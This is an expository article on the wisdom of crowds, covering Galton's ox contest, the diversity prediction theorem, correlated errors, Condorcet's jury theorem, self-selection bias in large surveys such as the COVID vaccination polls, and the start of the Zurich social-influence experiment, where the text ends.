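# The wisdom of crowds: when group estimates are accurate, and what self-selection and sequential feedback do to them

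## What the wisdom of crowds is and which conditions it is said to need

The wisdom of crowds is the statistical regularity that when many people answer the same question, their combined answer is often closer to the truth than most of the individual answers. People rely on this when they pool forecasts, count jurors' votes or pick a restaurant by its average rating. The combined answer, whether a number or a choice, is the *crowd estimate*, and the method of combining, such as an average or a majority vote, is the *aggregation rule*.

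### An ox at Plymouth

The best-known case comes from the 1906 West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence for a numbered card on which to guess the dressed weight of an ox, its weight after slaughter and preparation. The closest guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the cards, about 800 of them, and discarded thirteen as defective or illegible. *Vox Populi* (1907) reports that the median of the remaining 787 guesses was 1,207 lb, 0.8 per cent above the actual weight of 1,198 lb.

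Most individual guesses were much worse. One competitor in twenty guessed about 1,074 lb or less, and one in twenty about 1,293 lb or more. The middle half of the guesses ran from 1,162 to 1,236 lb, or from 45 lb below the published median to 29 lb above it, so the low guesses spread further from the median than the high ones. (Galton's text swaps "above" and "below" here, but his table is correct.) Galton could not explain this difference, though he suspected the competitors had used several different formulas.

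Galton had picked the median because a majority of voters would reject any higher figure as too high and any lower one as too low. Hooker, a correspondent of *Nature*, wanted the mean as well and calculated it from the published table as roughly 1,196 lb. Galton (1907) replied in *Ballot Box* that the exact figure was 1,197 lb, but he still preferred the median. He wrote that removing one value shifts the median by only half a place in the ranking but can change the mean of a small group a great deal. For that reason, he recommended the median to juries setting damages.

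A century later, the econometrician Kenneth Wallis went through Galton's working papers and found small errors in all three published figures (Wallis, 2014, *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*). The published median of 1,207 lb should have been 1,208 lb, the 394th of the 787 ranked guesses. The ox's published weight of 1,198 lb should have been 1,197 lb, since the organiser's letter gave it as 10 hundredweight, 2 quarters and 21 pounds. The median was therefore 11 lb too high, not 9. Galton's handwritten draft gives the correct 11 lb difference but the wrong weight for the ox, and it seems that he changed the wrong four-digit number when trying to make the subtraction work. With the ox's weight corrected, the mean guess is exactly right. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) still repeats the old figures.

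An exact hit is partly luck. Wallis quotes a standard deviation of about 62 lb for the guesses, so the mean of 787 independent guesses would typically miss the target by about 2 lb even if the crowd had no shared tendency to guess high or low.

### What counts as wisdom

Some individuals can still be more accurate than the crowd's combined answer. At Plymouth, the sole winner guessed 1,197 lb, which was as accurate as the mean and 11 lb closer than the median. Galton's table implies that roughly a tenth of the competitors came closer than the median did. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, define the effect as an aggregate opinion closer to the true value than most individual opinions. They call it a statistical phenomenon, not a psychological one, which means it doesn't require anyone in the crowd to become wiser.

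Being closer to the truth than most of the crowd is a low standard for a group estimate. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) points out that the median beats about half the crowd by construction, because if the truth lies above the median, everyone who guessed below the median is further away. The paper also names the winner of the contest as a natural standard of comparison. That standard is much harder to meet, but nobody knows beforehand who the winner will be. In *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004), the journalist James Surowiecki describes a class of 56 students who guessed the number of jelly beans in a jar. The jar held 850, the group estimate was 871, and one student did better. He argues that over ten such jars, one or two students would beat the group each time, but not the same ones.

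Larger-scale evidence supports him on consistency, but it shows a smaller advantage for the crowd on single questions than the ox and jelly-bean examples do. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, collected more than 500,000 answers from nearly 2,000 online workers to 1,000 questions on 50 topics. On a single question, the crowd estimate was more accurate than the typical person's, ranking on average at about the 65th percentile of individual answers. Over the twenty questions in a topic, the crowd rose to about the 85th percentile. The crowd was at least modestly better than average on every question, whereas even the best individuals did badly on some.

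### Numbers, choices and probabilities

When people estimate a number, a guess that is too high can offset one that is too low. Accuracy is usually measured by *collective error*, the squared distance between the crowd estimate and the truth, which is 121 for the corrected Plymouth median and 0 for the mean. The appropriate aggregation rule depends on the scale. Dietrich and List observe that averaging needs a scale that is not arbitrary. Temperatures can be averaged because averaging in Celsius and converting to Fahrenheit gives the same result as converting first. If it were arbitrary whether to measure earthquakes on a linear or a logarithmic scale, an average of severity estimates would have no meaning independent of the scale chosen. The median needs only an order from low to high, so it also works for exam grades. When people's guesses are off by factors rather than by amounts, researchers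 often use the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* guesses.

When people choose between options, their errors cannot offset each other in this way, because two wrong verdicts on a defendant do not average out to a right one. The crowd estimate is the option with the most votes, and its accuracy is measured by how often it is correct over many questions. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), majority voting works only if individuals do better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. If most people believe the same wrong thing, a larger crowd makes the wrong verdict more likely. A large majority does not guarantee a correct answer either. Lee and Lee (2017), in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, compared the size of the majority with its accuracy in nine domains and found that the relation took many different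 forms.

A probability for a future event is harder to test, because no single outcome can refute it. A forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain can be sound whether or not it rains. An evaluator can check *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, over a long run of forecasts. In Surowiecki's racetrack example, horses at odds of three to one win about a quarter of the time. But someone who gives every horse in a field of eight a one-in-eight chance will be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between the horses, so a good test also rewards forecasts that separate winners from losers. Simoiu and colleagues included five topics that asked for the probability of a future event. Answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, and the correct answer was taken to be 100 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

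### Surowiecki's four conditions

Surowiecki's book made the phrase "wisdom of crowds" popular, and with it a list of four conditions that a crowd should meet.

*Diversity* means that each person has some private information, even if it is only an eccentric reading of facts that everyone knows. To estimate the number of jelly beans in the jar, one student counts a layer and multiplies, while another remembers how many came in a bag. *Independence* means that people's opinions do not depend on the opinions of those around them. A written ballot protects independence because hesitant people cannot look round before voting, as they can in a show of hands. *Decentralisation* means that people can specialise and draw on local knowledge. One of Surowiecki's examples of collective intelligence, the carton of milk waiting in a convenience store at two in the morning, illustrates this. The shopkeeper,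 the driver and the dairy each knew their own part of the job, and no central planner had to know all of it. *Aggregation* means that some mechanism turns the private judgments into a collective one. A bookmaker's point spread does this for football by moving as bets come in until the two sides attract about the same amount of money.

His most dramatic case meets all four conditions. In May 1968 the US submarine *Scorpion* vanished in the North Atlantic, and the navy began with a search area twenty miles across. The naval officer John Craven assembled mathematicians, submarine specialists and salvage men, and did not let them confer. Each bet bottles of whisky on why the submarine got into trouble, how fast it sank and how steeply. Craven combined the bets using Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating probabilities with new information. The wreck lay 220 yards from the resulting spot, which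 no member of the team had picked. But this is a single case, and people retell it because it came out well. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* criticizes much of the evidence for the effect as anecdotal, including Galton's ox.

The list is a popular summary, not a theorem. Surowiecki's own introduction names only three conditions, and the first chapter adds aggregation. He argues that a group which meets the conditions is likely to be accurate because individual errors cancel. But errors cancel only if they scatter around the truth, and the conditions don't guarantee that. *Bias* is the part of the error that people share on average, and adding more people does not remove it. If most of the competitors at Plymouth had mistakenly guessed the live weight, an estimate from 8,000 cards would have been as wrong as one from 800. Surowiecki comes close to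 this point when he says that the guesses must contain some information, and that a crowd of children trading shares after the *Challenger* disaster would have been unlikely to identify the company at fault.

Two of his terms, *independence* and *diversity*, also need more precise definitions before they can be measured. Strict independence means that knowing one person's error does not help predict another's. In practice, researchers settle for having people answer without seeing or copying each other. This does not guarantee independent errors, since strangers who read the same newspaper may make similar mistakes. *Error correlation* measures how far people's errors go in the same direction, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Diversity is usually measured as the variance of the answers around the crowd estimate, but a wide spread does little good by itself. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of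 LLM Crowds*, a study of crowds made of language models, treats the relevant kind of diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than spread among the estimates. Mavrodiev and colleagues add that diversity does not help a crowd that is completely ignorant or one whose opinions lean heavily to one side.

When a crowd answers several connected questions, its combined estimates can contradict each other. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who each estimate output per worker, the number of workers and total output. Each expert's figures multiply correctly, but the median output per worker (106 thousand euros) times the median number of workers (26 million) is 2,756 billion euros, while the median estimate of total output is 2,900 billion. Using means also produces a mismatch.

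### Who answers, and what they have already seen

Real crowds differ from the ideal mainly in that people choose whether to answer and often see earlier answers before giving their own.

Within weeks of Galton's article, F. H. Perry-Coste wrote to *Nature* that most entrants in such contests were probably butchers, farmers or others who worked with cattle, so Galton had recorded a *vox expertorum*, a voice of experts, rather than a *vox populi*. He thought many of them also entered often and compared notes afterwards. Galton replied that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts and that the wildest guesses did not look like those of experts. But he admitted that he had no facts to test this, and suggested adding a line for "Occupation" to future cards.

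Perry-Coste's objection is about *self-selection*, which occurs when people choose whether to take part, so that those who do may differ from those who do not. Galton credited the sixpenny fee with keeping out practical jokers. Selection probably helped at Plymouth, but it may do harm on a rating site if most of the people who write reviews are either delighted or furious. Sometimes the current crowd estimate affects who joins, as when a high average rating attracts more raters. This special case is called *endogenous crowd formation*.

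The other departure is *social influence*, a change in a person's answer caused by seeing other people's answers. This can happen under *sequential feedback*, where people answer in turn and later ones see earlier answers or their running total. The bookmaker's point spread is a good example of aggregation but a poor one of independence, because every bettor sees the current line before placing a bet. In the extreme case, an *information cascade*, people follow earlier choices regardless of their own information. But some methods are designed to let people see earlier work. In *sequential collaboration*, each person receives the latest version of an answer and either keeps or changes it, which is roughly how a Wikipedia article grows.

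Researchers have studied these departures using theory, experiments and records of live systems, and none of these is enough alone. A model lets researchers vary one assumption at a time and test it from many starting points. Mavrodiev and colleagues simulated 100 agents, each drawn towards the group's average and back towards its own first guess. The guesses began heavily skewed, with a few very high ones, and the crowd estimate was the geometric mean. As the guesses converge, the arithmetic mean stays the same and the geometric mean rises towards it. This makes the crowd estimate more accurate if the true value is well above the initial estimate, and less accurate if it is below. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether social influence is good or bad for crowds in general. However, the modeller has to assume how strongly real people respond to one another.

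Experiments can measure that response because the researcher knows the right answer and randomly assigns what each participant sees. Simoiu and colleagues showed some participants the last three answers, others the three most confident answers, and others the crowd's answer so far. Only the group that saw the crowd's answer did worse collectively than participants who saw nothing. But the researchers recruited and paid everyone and presented the topics in random order, so we can learn little from the experiment about who would have chosen to answer which questions.

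Live systems record who takes part, often in enormous numbers and with something at stake, but they seldom provide a fair comparison, and many of the things people rate have no true value to check against. Surowiecki reports that on the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* the studio audience gave the right answer 91 per cent of the time, against almost 65 per cent for the friends and relatives whom contestants telephoned. He grants that the comparison would not survive scientific scrutiny, since the two groups did not always face the same questions, though he thinks it unlikely that the audiences had the easier ones. They may have, because the questions grew harder as the game went on, and contestants who used the audience's help early would have produced such a gap.

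## The mathematics of averaging: correlation, diversity and self-selection

Even without an experiment, the arithmetic of combining answers shows how much accuracy a crowd can gain from its size, and how quickly shared errors or a slightly unrepresentative set of volunteers can cancel that gain.

### Average error minus diversity

Suppose four people guess a quantity whose true value is 100, and their guesses are 70, 90, 110 and 150. The mean is 105, so the collective error is 5², or 25. The squared individual errors are 900, 100, 100 and 2,500, which average 900. The diversity of the guesses, their variance around 105, is 875. The collective error equals the average individual error minus the diversity, or 900 − 875 = 25.

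The same relation holds for any set of guesses when the crowd estimate is their mean:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

The average individual error here is the mean of the squared individual errors. To prove the relation, we can write each person's error as the guess minus the crowd's mean, plus the crowd's mean minus the truth. Squaring this sum gives the square of each difference plus twice their product. The products add up to zero over the whole crowd because the differences above the mean balance those below it. The average individual error therefore equals diversity plus collective error, which rearranges into the formula.

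In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1995), Krogh and Vedelsby derived this result for groups of neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples how to turn an input into an output. Their version also covers weighted averages, provided the weights are not negative and sum to one. The social scientist Scott Page later presented it as the *diversity prediction theorem* (2007), the name still used in research on crowds.

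Because a variance cannot be negative, the collective error never exceeds the average individual error. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that the theorem guarantees nothing more. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that this guarantee holds whether or not the guesses are independent.

Greater diversity does not necessarily make a crowd more accurate, because changing the guesses usually changes both terms on the right of the formula. If the person who guessed 150 had guessed 190, diversity would rise from 875 to 2,075, but the average individual error would rise from 900 to 2,300 and the collective error from 25 to 225. If instead the person who guessed 110 had guessed 90, diversity would rise only to 900, but the crowd estimate would be exactly right. The average individual error would stay at 900, because 110 and 90 both miss by 10.

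*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises Page for arguing that large diversity implies a small collective error. The average individual error is always at least as large as the diversity, so a very diverse crowd must include people who are far from the truth. The paper equates the theorem with Pythagoras's theorem. For the four guessers, the right-angled triangle has sides of 5 and about 29.6 and a hypotenuse of 30.

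Krogh and Vedelsby found the same trade-off in practice. They trained five networks to reproduce a simple square wave from 200 examples and withheld a different batch of examples from each network to make them disagree. This left each network with less to learn from, so its own error could be expected to rise along with the disagreement. Withholding 40 examples per network left the group's error the same as withholding none, and in other set-ups withholding examples sometimes lowered the group's error and sometimes raised it. For human forecasters, *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* reports no evidence of a meaningful correlation between diversity of estimates and collective error.

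Unlike the other two quantities, diversity can be calculated without knowing the truth. Since the average individual error cannot be smaller than the diversity, wide disagreement means that individual estimates are badly wrong on average. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training examples for their networks, picking from 800 random inputs the one on which the networks disagreed most. The networks learned significantly better from these examples than from random ones. Close agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because people can agree on a wrong answer.

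The theorem also explains how discussion can make individuals more accurate but their collective estimate less accurate. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) applies it before and after people revise their opinions, and finds that the change in average individual error equals the change in collective error plus the change in diversity. If the four guessers talk and all settle on 110, nobody is further from the truth than before, and the average individual error falls from 900 to 100. But diversity falls by more, from 875 to zero, so the collective error rises from 25 to 100.

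### Correlated errors and shared bias

The diversity prediction theorem describes guesses that people have already made. Predicting how accurate a crowd will be requires assumptions about where errors come from. The simplest assumptions are that everyone's error has the same variance s², that each pair of people has the same error correlation r, and that nobody guesses too high or too low on average.

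The variance of the crowd's mean then follows from squaring the sum of n errors. There are n squares, each with an expected value of s², and n(n − 1) products of two different people's errors, each with an expected value of rs². Dividing the total by n² gives

variance of the mean = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

With r = 0 this is s²/n, so the mean of a hundred independent people has a hundredth of one person's expected squared error. With any positive correlation, only the second term shrinks as people join. At r = 0.2, the mean of a hundred people has a variance of 0.208s², slightly more than the 0.2s² for five independent people. No crowd with that correlation, however large, can be more accurate than those five. In general, the limit is 1/r independent people. The table shows how many independent people would be as accurate as crowds of various sizes.

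| Error correlation | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

A correlation of 0.01 between people's errors would be hard to detect in any one pair. It barely affects the accuracy of a group of ten, but it makes the average of a thousand estimates only about as accurate as the average of 91 independent ones.

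Real people differ in expertise, and some pairs have more in common than others. Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, handle this general case with a covariance matrix, a table that lists each person's error variance and how each pair's errors vary together. The variance of the simple mean is the sum of all the entries divided by n². Razaq and Altafini show that when opinions are correlated, the weights that minimise the variance may be negative for some people. For example, if an expert's errors have a standard deviation of 1, a novice's have a standard deviation of 3, and the correlation between them is 0.8, the novice mostly makes a magnified version of the expert's mistakes. Subtracting some of the novice's answer therefore removes some of the expert's error. The best weights are about 1.27 for the expert and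 −0.27 for the novice, and they reduce the variance from 1 for the expert alone to 0.62.

Bias has to be added separately. If everyone shares a bias b, the expected collective error is

b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

If each person's estimate has a bias of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, and the correlation between people's errors is 0.2, one person's expected squared error is 1,000. The average of a hundred people's estimates has an expected squared error of 287, and with an unlimited number of people it would be 280. Making everyone's errors independent would cut that 280 by 180, leaving the 100 due to bias.

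Bias and correlated error are easy to confuse because both make people wrong together. A biased crowd is wrong in the same direction on question after question, while a crowd with correlated errors may guess too high this week and too low next week, depending on what its members have all been reading. On a single question, nobody can tell the two apart, and neither can be detected from the spread of the answers. In the example above, the guesses of a hundred people would have a standard deviation of about 27. An analyst who assumed the errors were independent would calculate a margin of error of about 2.7 for the mean, but the mean would typically miss by about 17.

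### How little a "wise" crowd needs

Whether a crowd with correlated and biased members can be wise depends on the definition of wisdom. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgments has a smaller expected squared error than the judgment of one member picked at random. The random pick can favour people with a good record, which makes the comparison harder for the crowd.

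When everyone is equally likely to be picked, a simple average passes this test even if the estimates are not independent. This follows from the diversity prediction theorem, because the expected error of a randomly picked member is the average individual error. However correlated or biased the errors are, the average does at least as well as the randomly picked member, and it ties only if everyone always gives the same answer.

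The simple average can do worse than a randomly picked member when the pick favours skilled members. Suppose two unbiased judges have independent errors, one with a variance of 1 and the other with a variance of 9. Their simple average has a variance of 2.5. Picking the better judge nine times out of ten gives an expected squared error of 1.8, so by this standard the simple average is not wise. But a weighted average with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 has a variance of 0.9, which is lower than the better judge's. Davis-Stober and colleagues prove that some set of weights chosen in advance always makes the crowd wise. The weighted form of the diversity prediction theorem shows that weighting each person by their chance of being picked is enough.

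They found that groups have the greatest advantage over individuals when members' judgments are not independent but as negatively correlated as possible, so that one person tends to be too high when another is too low. They compare this to a financial portfolio, where an asset that does well when the others do badly may be worth holding even if its own returns are modest. Similarly, a less skilled person who makes different mistakes can be a better addition than another expert. Negative correlation is limited in a large crowd, since a hundred people cannot all disagree with each other. In the formula for equal correlations, r cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.01 for a hundred people. Even so, at r = −0.005 a hundred people would be equivalent to 198 independent ones.

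The definition's weakness is that a wise crowd can still be badly wrong. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Simmons, Nelson, Galak and Frederick (2011), who had manipulated the betting information that people saw before predicting sports results. Simmons and colleagues had questioned whether these crowds were wise, because the information gave their members a shared bias. The reanalysis confirmed the bias and found the crowd "not particularly accurate", but the crowd's predictions were still better than individuals' predictions in every condition. Both conclusions are right by their own standards. The comparison with individuals helps someone decide whether to average a group's answers or ask one member, but anyone considering betting money on the result needs to know the absolute error.

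### Majority votes

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how adding people to a group affects the accuracy of its majority vote on questions with two possible answers. His *jury theorem* assumes an odd number of voters who each have the same probability p of being right, independently of one another. If p is above one half, the majority in a group of three or more is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, the majority's accuracy falls towards zero as the group grows.

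If voters are independent and each is right with probability p = 0.6, a majority of three voters is right 64.8 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75.3 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 97.9 per cent of the time. With p = 0.4, the corresponding figures are 35.2, 24.7 and 2.1 per cent. With p = 0.5, the majority is right half the time for any odd number of voters.

The effect of adding two voters to a group shows why one half is the dividing line. The newcomers can change the verdict only if the group had a majority of one and both vote against it. They correct a wrong verdict if both are right, and overturn a correct one if both are wrong. When p is above one half, the first outcome is more likely than the second. When a group grows from one voter to three at p = 0.6, the chance of correcting a wrong verdict is 0.4 × 0.6², or 14.4 per cent, and the chance of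 overturning a correct one is 0.6 × 0.4², or 9.6 per cent. The larger group is therefore 4.8 percentage points more likely to be right.

When voters are each right less than half the time, taking a majority vote makes the group less accurate than its members. A majority of 101 voters who are each right 40 per cent of the time does far worse than any one of them. Averaging numbers does not carry this risk, because the error of the mean is never larger than the average individual error, however biased people are.

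Correlation also limits the accuracy of majority votes. Suppose the evidence is misleading on a fifth of questions, so that each voter has only a 30 per cent chance of being right, and that on the rest each has a 67.5 per cent chance. Individual accuracy over all the questions is still 60 per cent. But the majority vote of a large group will get nearly all the misleading questions wrong and nearly all the rest right, so its accuracy levels off at 80 per cent. Three such voters do about as well as Condorcet's theorem predicts, and the shortfall becomes obvious only in larger groups.

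### Mean, median or geometric mean

The results so far for numerical guesses concern the mean or a weighted mean. When the guesses are lopsided, other aggregation rules can give very different answers. Suppose five people guess the number of beads in a large jar as 100, 200, 400, 800 and 10,000. The median is 400, the geometric mean is about 577 and the arithmetic mean is 2,300. If the last person had guessed 100,000 instead, the median would still be 400, but the geometric mean would rise to about 915 and the arithmetic mean to 20,300.

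Which average is best depends on how people's errors are distributed. The arithmetic mean is a natural choice if overestimates and underestimates of the same size are equally likely. The geometric mean is suited to errors that multiply the truth by some factor, because it averages logarithms, in which guessing double and guessing half cancel out. It only works if every guess is greater than zero. The median works if a guess is as likely to be too high as too low, whatever the shape of the distribution.

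In a *log-normal* distribution, where the logarithms of the guesses follow a bell curve, the median and the geometric mean are equal and the arithmetic mean is higher. It is 1.65 times as high if the logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, and 7.4 times as high if they have a standard deviation of 2. A larger crowd doesn't close this gap. Real guesses are often skewed in this way. In one experiment described by Mavrodiev and colleagues, the arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than individuals' first estimates in only 21.3 per cent of cases, while the geometric mean was closer in 77.1 per cent.

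The figure of 21.3 per cent is consistent with the diversity prediction theorem. If the jar holds 400 beads, the mean of 2,300 is further from the truth than four of the five guesses. Its squared error is 3.6 million, which is still much smaller than the average individual squared error of 18.5 million, because nearly all of that average comes from the guess of 10,000. Since one wild guess can dominate the average error, the theorem can hold even when the mean is less accurate than almost every individual guess.

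Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) show in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* that, for many skewed distributions, giving extra weight to one person chosen at random makes the crowd estimate more likely to be close to the truth than weighting everyone equally. In the bead example, the simple mean is far too high, and four out of five people would pull it down if given the extra weight. The fifth, who guessed 10,000, would make the estimate much worse. Random extra weighting can therefore be more accurate most of the time and still have a larger expected squared error than equal weighting, so the choice between them depends on whether rare large errors matter.

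The median resists wild guesses without this gamble, but it lacks the mean's guarantee that its squared error won't exceed the average individual squared error. If three people guess 100, 110 and 200 and the truth is 200, the median has a squared error of 8,100, against an individual average of about 6,033. The extreme guess was right, but its distance from the other guesses had no effect on the median. The choice between mean and median hardly mattered in the economic forecasting contests studied in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, where the average relative error was 0.20 with the mean and 0.19 with the median, each with an uncertainty of 0.01.

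### Self-selection and the apparent size of a crowd

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for how far self-selection moves the average of those who answer from the average of everyone who could have:

volunteers' average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that takes part, σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the whole population, and ρ is the correlation between taking part (1 for those who do, 0 for those who don't) and the answer each person gives or would have given. Meng calls ρ the *data defect correlation*. It is positive if people with high answers are more likely to take part.

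Like the diversity prediction theorem, this is an identity and needs no assumption about probability. The difference between the two averages equals the covariance between taking part and the answer, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of the two variables, and the standard deviation of taking part is √(f(1 − f)), so dividing by f gives the formula.

Even a tiny correlation ρ between taking part and giving a particular answer can make a large crowd much less accurate. Suppose half of a population of a million would answer yes to a question, and 10,000 people volunteer to answer it. ρ is 0.005 if about 1.05 per cent of the yes side and 0.95 per cent of the no side take part. About 5,250 volunteers then say yes and 4,750 say no, so the crowd estimate is 52.5 per cent instead of 50. A random sample of about 400 people would typically miss by the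 same amount. The equivalent random sample size is roughly f/(1 − f) divided by ρ², where f is the fraction of the population taking part, which here gives 404. An analyst who treated the volunteers as a random sample would report 52.5 per cent with a margin of error of about one point, a range that excludes the true figure.

The same correlation is more harmful in a larger population. Random sampling typically produces a ρ of around 1/√N in a population of N people, or 0.001 for a million. A correlation of 0.005 is five times what chance would produce in a population of a million, and about 76 times what it would produce among the roughly 230 million Americans who were eligible to vote in 2016. Meng used the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a survey of voting intentions, to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and planning to vote for Donald Trump. At that level,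 answers from 2.3 million people, 1 per cent of the electorate, would be no more accurate than those of about 400 people chosen at random. In the survey data, the results in states with more voters tended to fall further outside the usual margins of error. If the correlation were 0.05, even answers from half the electorate, 115 million people, would be no more accurate than those of 400 people chosen at random.

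Nobody can calculate ρ from the answers alone, because everyone who answered took part. The calculation also requires a figure for the whole population from an outside source. One became available in 2021, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted how many adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared this count with three online surveys. One recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week for researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 respondents per wave, and the Axios–Ipsos poll had about 1,000.

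The smallest survey, Axios–Ipsos, was the most accurate. By mid-May it overestimated vaccine uptake by about 4 percentage points, compared with 14 for the Census Bureau's survey and 17 for Facebook's. In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly answers gave an estimate no more accurate than fewer than ten answers from a random sample would. About one adult in a thousand took part, so this loss of accuracy implies a correlation of only about 0.01 between taking part and being vaccinated.

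The Facebook survey was wrong partly because it under-represented people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, by nearly 20 points even after weighting. But the Census Bureau adjusted its answers for education and race, and its error was still large. Axios–Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave internet access to people who had none. A small sample did not by itself prevent error, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the CDC figure.

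Surveys in Germany and India show the same pattern. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) compared 34 German surveys with the official vaccination rate for people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 points. Most surveys overestimated the rate, but seven of the eight earliest underestimated it, so a correction based on early results would have made the later ones worse. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024) found that in India, a Facebook survey with a median of 25,000 respondents had an average error of 37 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for a designed survey of about 2,700.

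Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defended the US Facebook survey, which they helped to run. Responding to an earlier draft by Bradley and colleagues, they agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination, but said its purpose was to follow trends and compare places. If the bias is about the same everywhere, it cancels out when places are compared. By early May, the survey's ranking of states had a correlation of 0.8 with the official one. Even in late March, when the survey's ranking was close to its worst, they calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as accurately. They also pointed out that ρ, when calculated from a benchmark, reflects other errors as well as selection, such as respondents misreporting whether they had been vaccinated.

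The defence works better for comparisons between states than for trends. Bradley and colleagues found a similar improvement in the state rankings by May, but the Facebook survey's national error had grown from a few points in January to 17, so the survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. A crowd can evidently rank things well even when it measures them poorly, so one figure for its effective size doesn't cover both uses.

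Bradley and colleagues call the surveys an example of a "Big Data Paradox", in which more data magnify the effect of bias. The statistician Andrew Gelman objected, in comments quoted in *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), that smaller versions of the same surveys would have been just as biased. He is right about the estimates. If 20,000 people had volunteered in the example above, in the same proportions, the crowd estimate would still have been 52.5 per cent, but the reported margin of error would have been smaller, making the wrong answer look more certain.

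If something is known about who stays away, discarding some answers can make a crowd's estimate more accurate, even though the crowd becomes smaller. *Comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"* proposes dropping some answers from the over-represented side. In one example, an earlier survey shows that people who would answer yes had a 6 per cent chance of taking part, and the others only 4 per cent. An evenly split population would then produce a sample that is 60 per cent yes. Discarding a third of the yes answers at random restores the balance. The method depends on the earlier survey still being a good guide, and the German results suggest that this is not always a safe assumption.

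The analysis so far treats the population's average answer as the target, which is correct for a survey. When a crowd estimates a fact, the population's average may be wrong, and self-selection can then bring the crowd closer to the truth. If the people of Plymouth would have overestimated the ox's weight by 20 lb on average, and those who bought a card guessed 18 lb lower than the town's average, the crowd estimate would have been only 2 lb too high. The error under Meng's formula would be 18 lb, even though self-selection had brought the estimate closer to the true weight. Where the current crowd estimate affects who joins, as it can on rating sites, ρ may also change as the crowd grows, so a correlation measured among early arrivals may not hold for later ones.

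## Experiments in which people revise their estimates after seeing others'

Social influence changes people's answers, whereas self-selection changes whose answers go into the crowd estimate. Researchers cannot predict from arithmetic alone how far people will move once they learn what others think, so they have measured it in experiments where everyone first answers alone, then sees other people's answers, and then answers again. The first round gives an independent crowd estimate to compare with the later ones. A control group that revises without seeing others' answers shows how much of the change comes from thinking twice.

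### Five rounds in Zurich

Much of the later debate started with an experiment by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They recruited 144 students at ETH Zurich for twelve sessions of twelve. The students sat in separate cubicles and could not talk. Each group answered six questions about Switzerland, on topics such as crime and geography. The researchers chose questions that few students would be able to answer exactly but most would have some idea about. Each student gave five estimates in a row for every question, and rated their confidence on a six-point scale after the first and the last.

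The information students saw between rounds varied by question. For two of the six questions, the control condition, they saw only their own previous estimate. For another two, they also saw the arithmetic mean of the group's latest estimates. For the last two, they saw a graph of everyone's estimates in all the previous rounds, along with the latest figures. The pairing of questions and conditions changed between sessions so that four groups answered each question in each condition.

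Students earned 1.40 Swiss francs for an estimate within 10 per cent of the truth, and less for estimates within 20 and 40 per cent. They learned the right answer only after the fifth round. They earned nothing for agreeing with the group, so they had a financial reason to move towards the others' estimates only if they believed this would bring them closer to the truth.

The first estimates, which the students made before seeing anyone else's, show how much the aggregation rule matters.

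| Question | True value | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss population density (per km²) | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Border with Italy (km) | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| Zurich's gain in inhabitants, 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |
| Murders, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Rapes, 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 285 | 250 |
| Assaults, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

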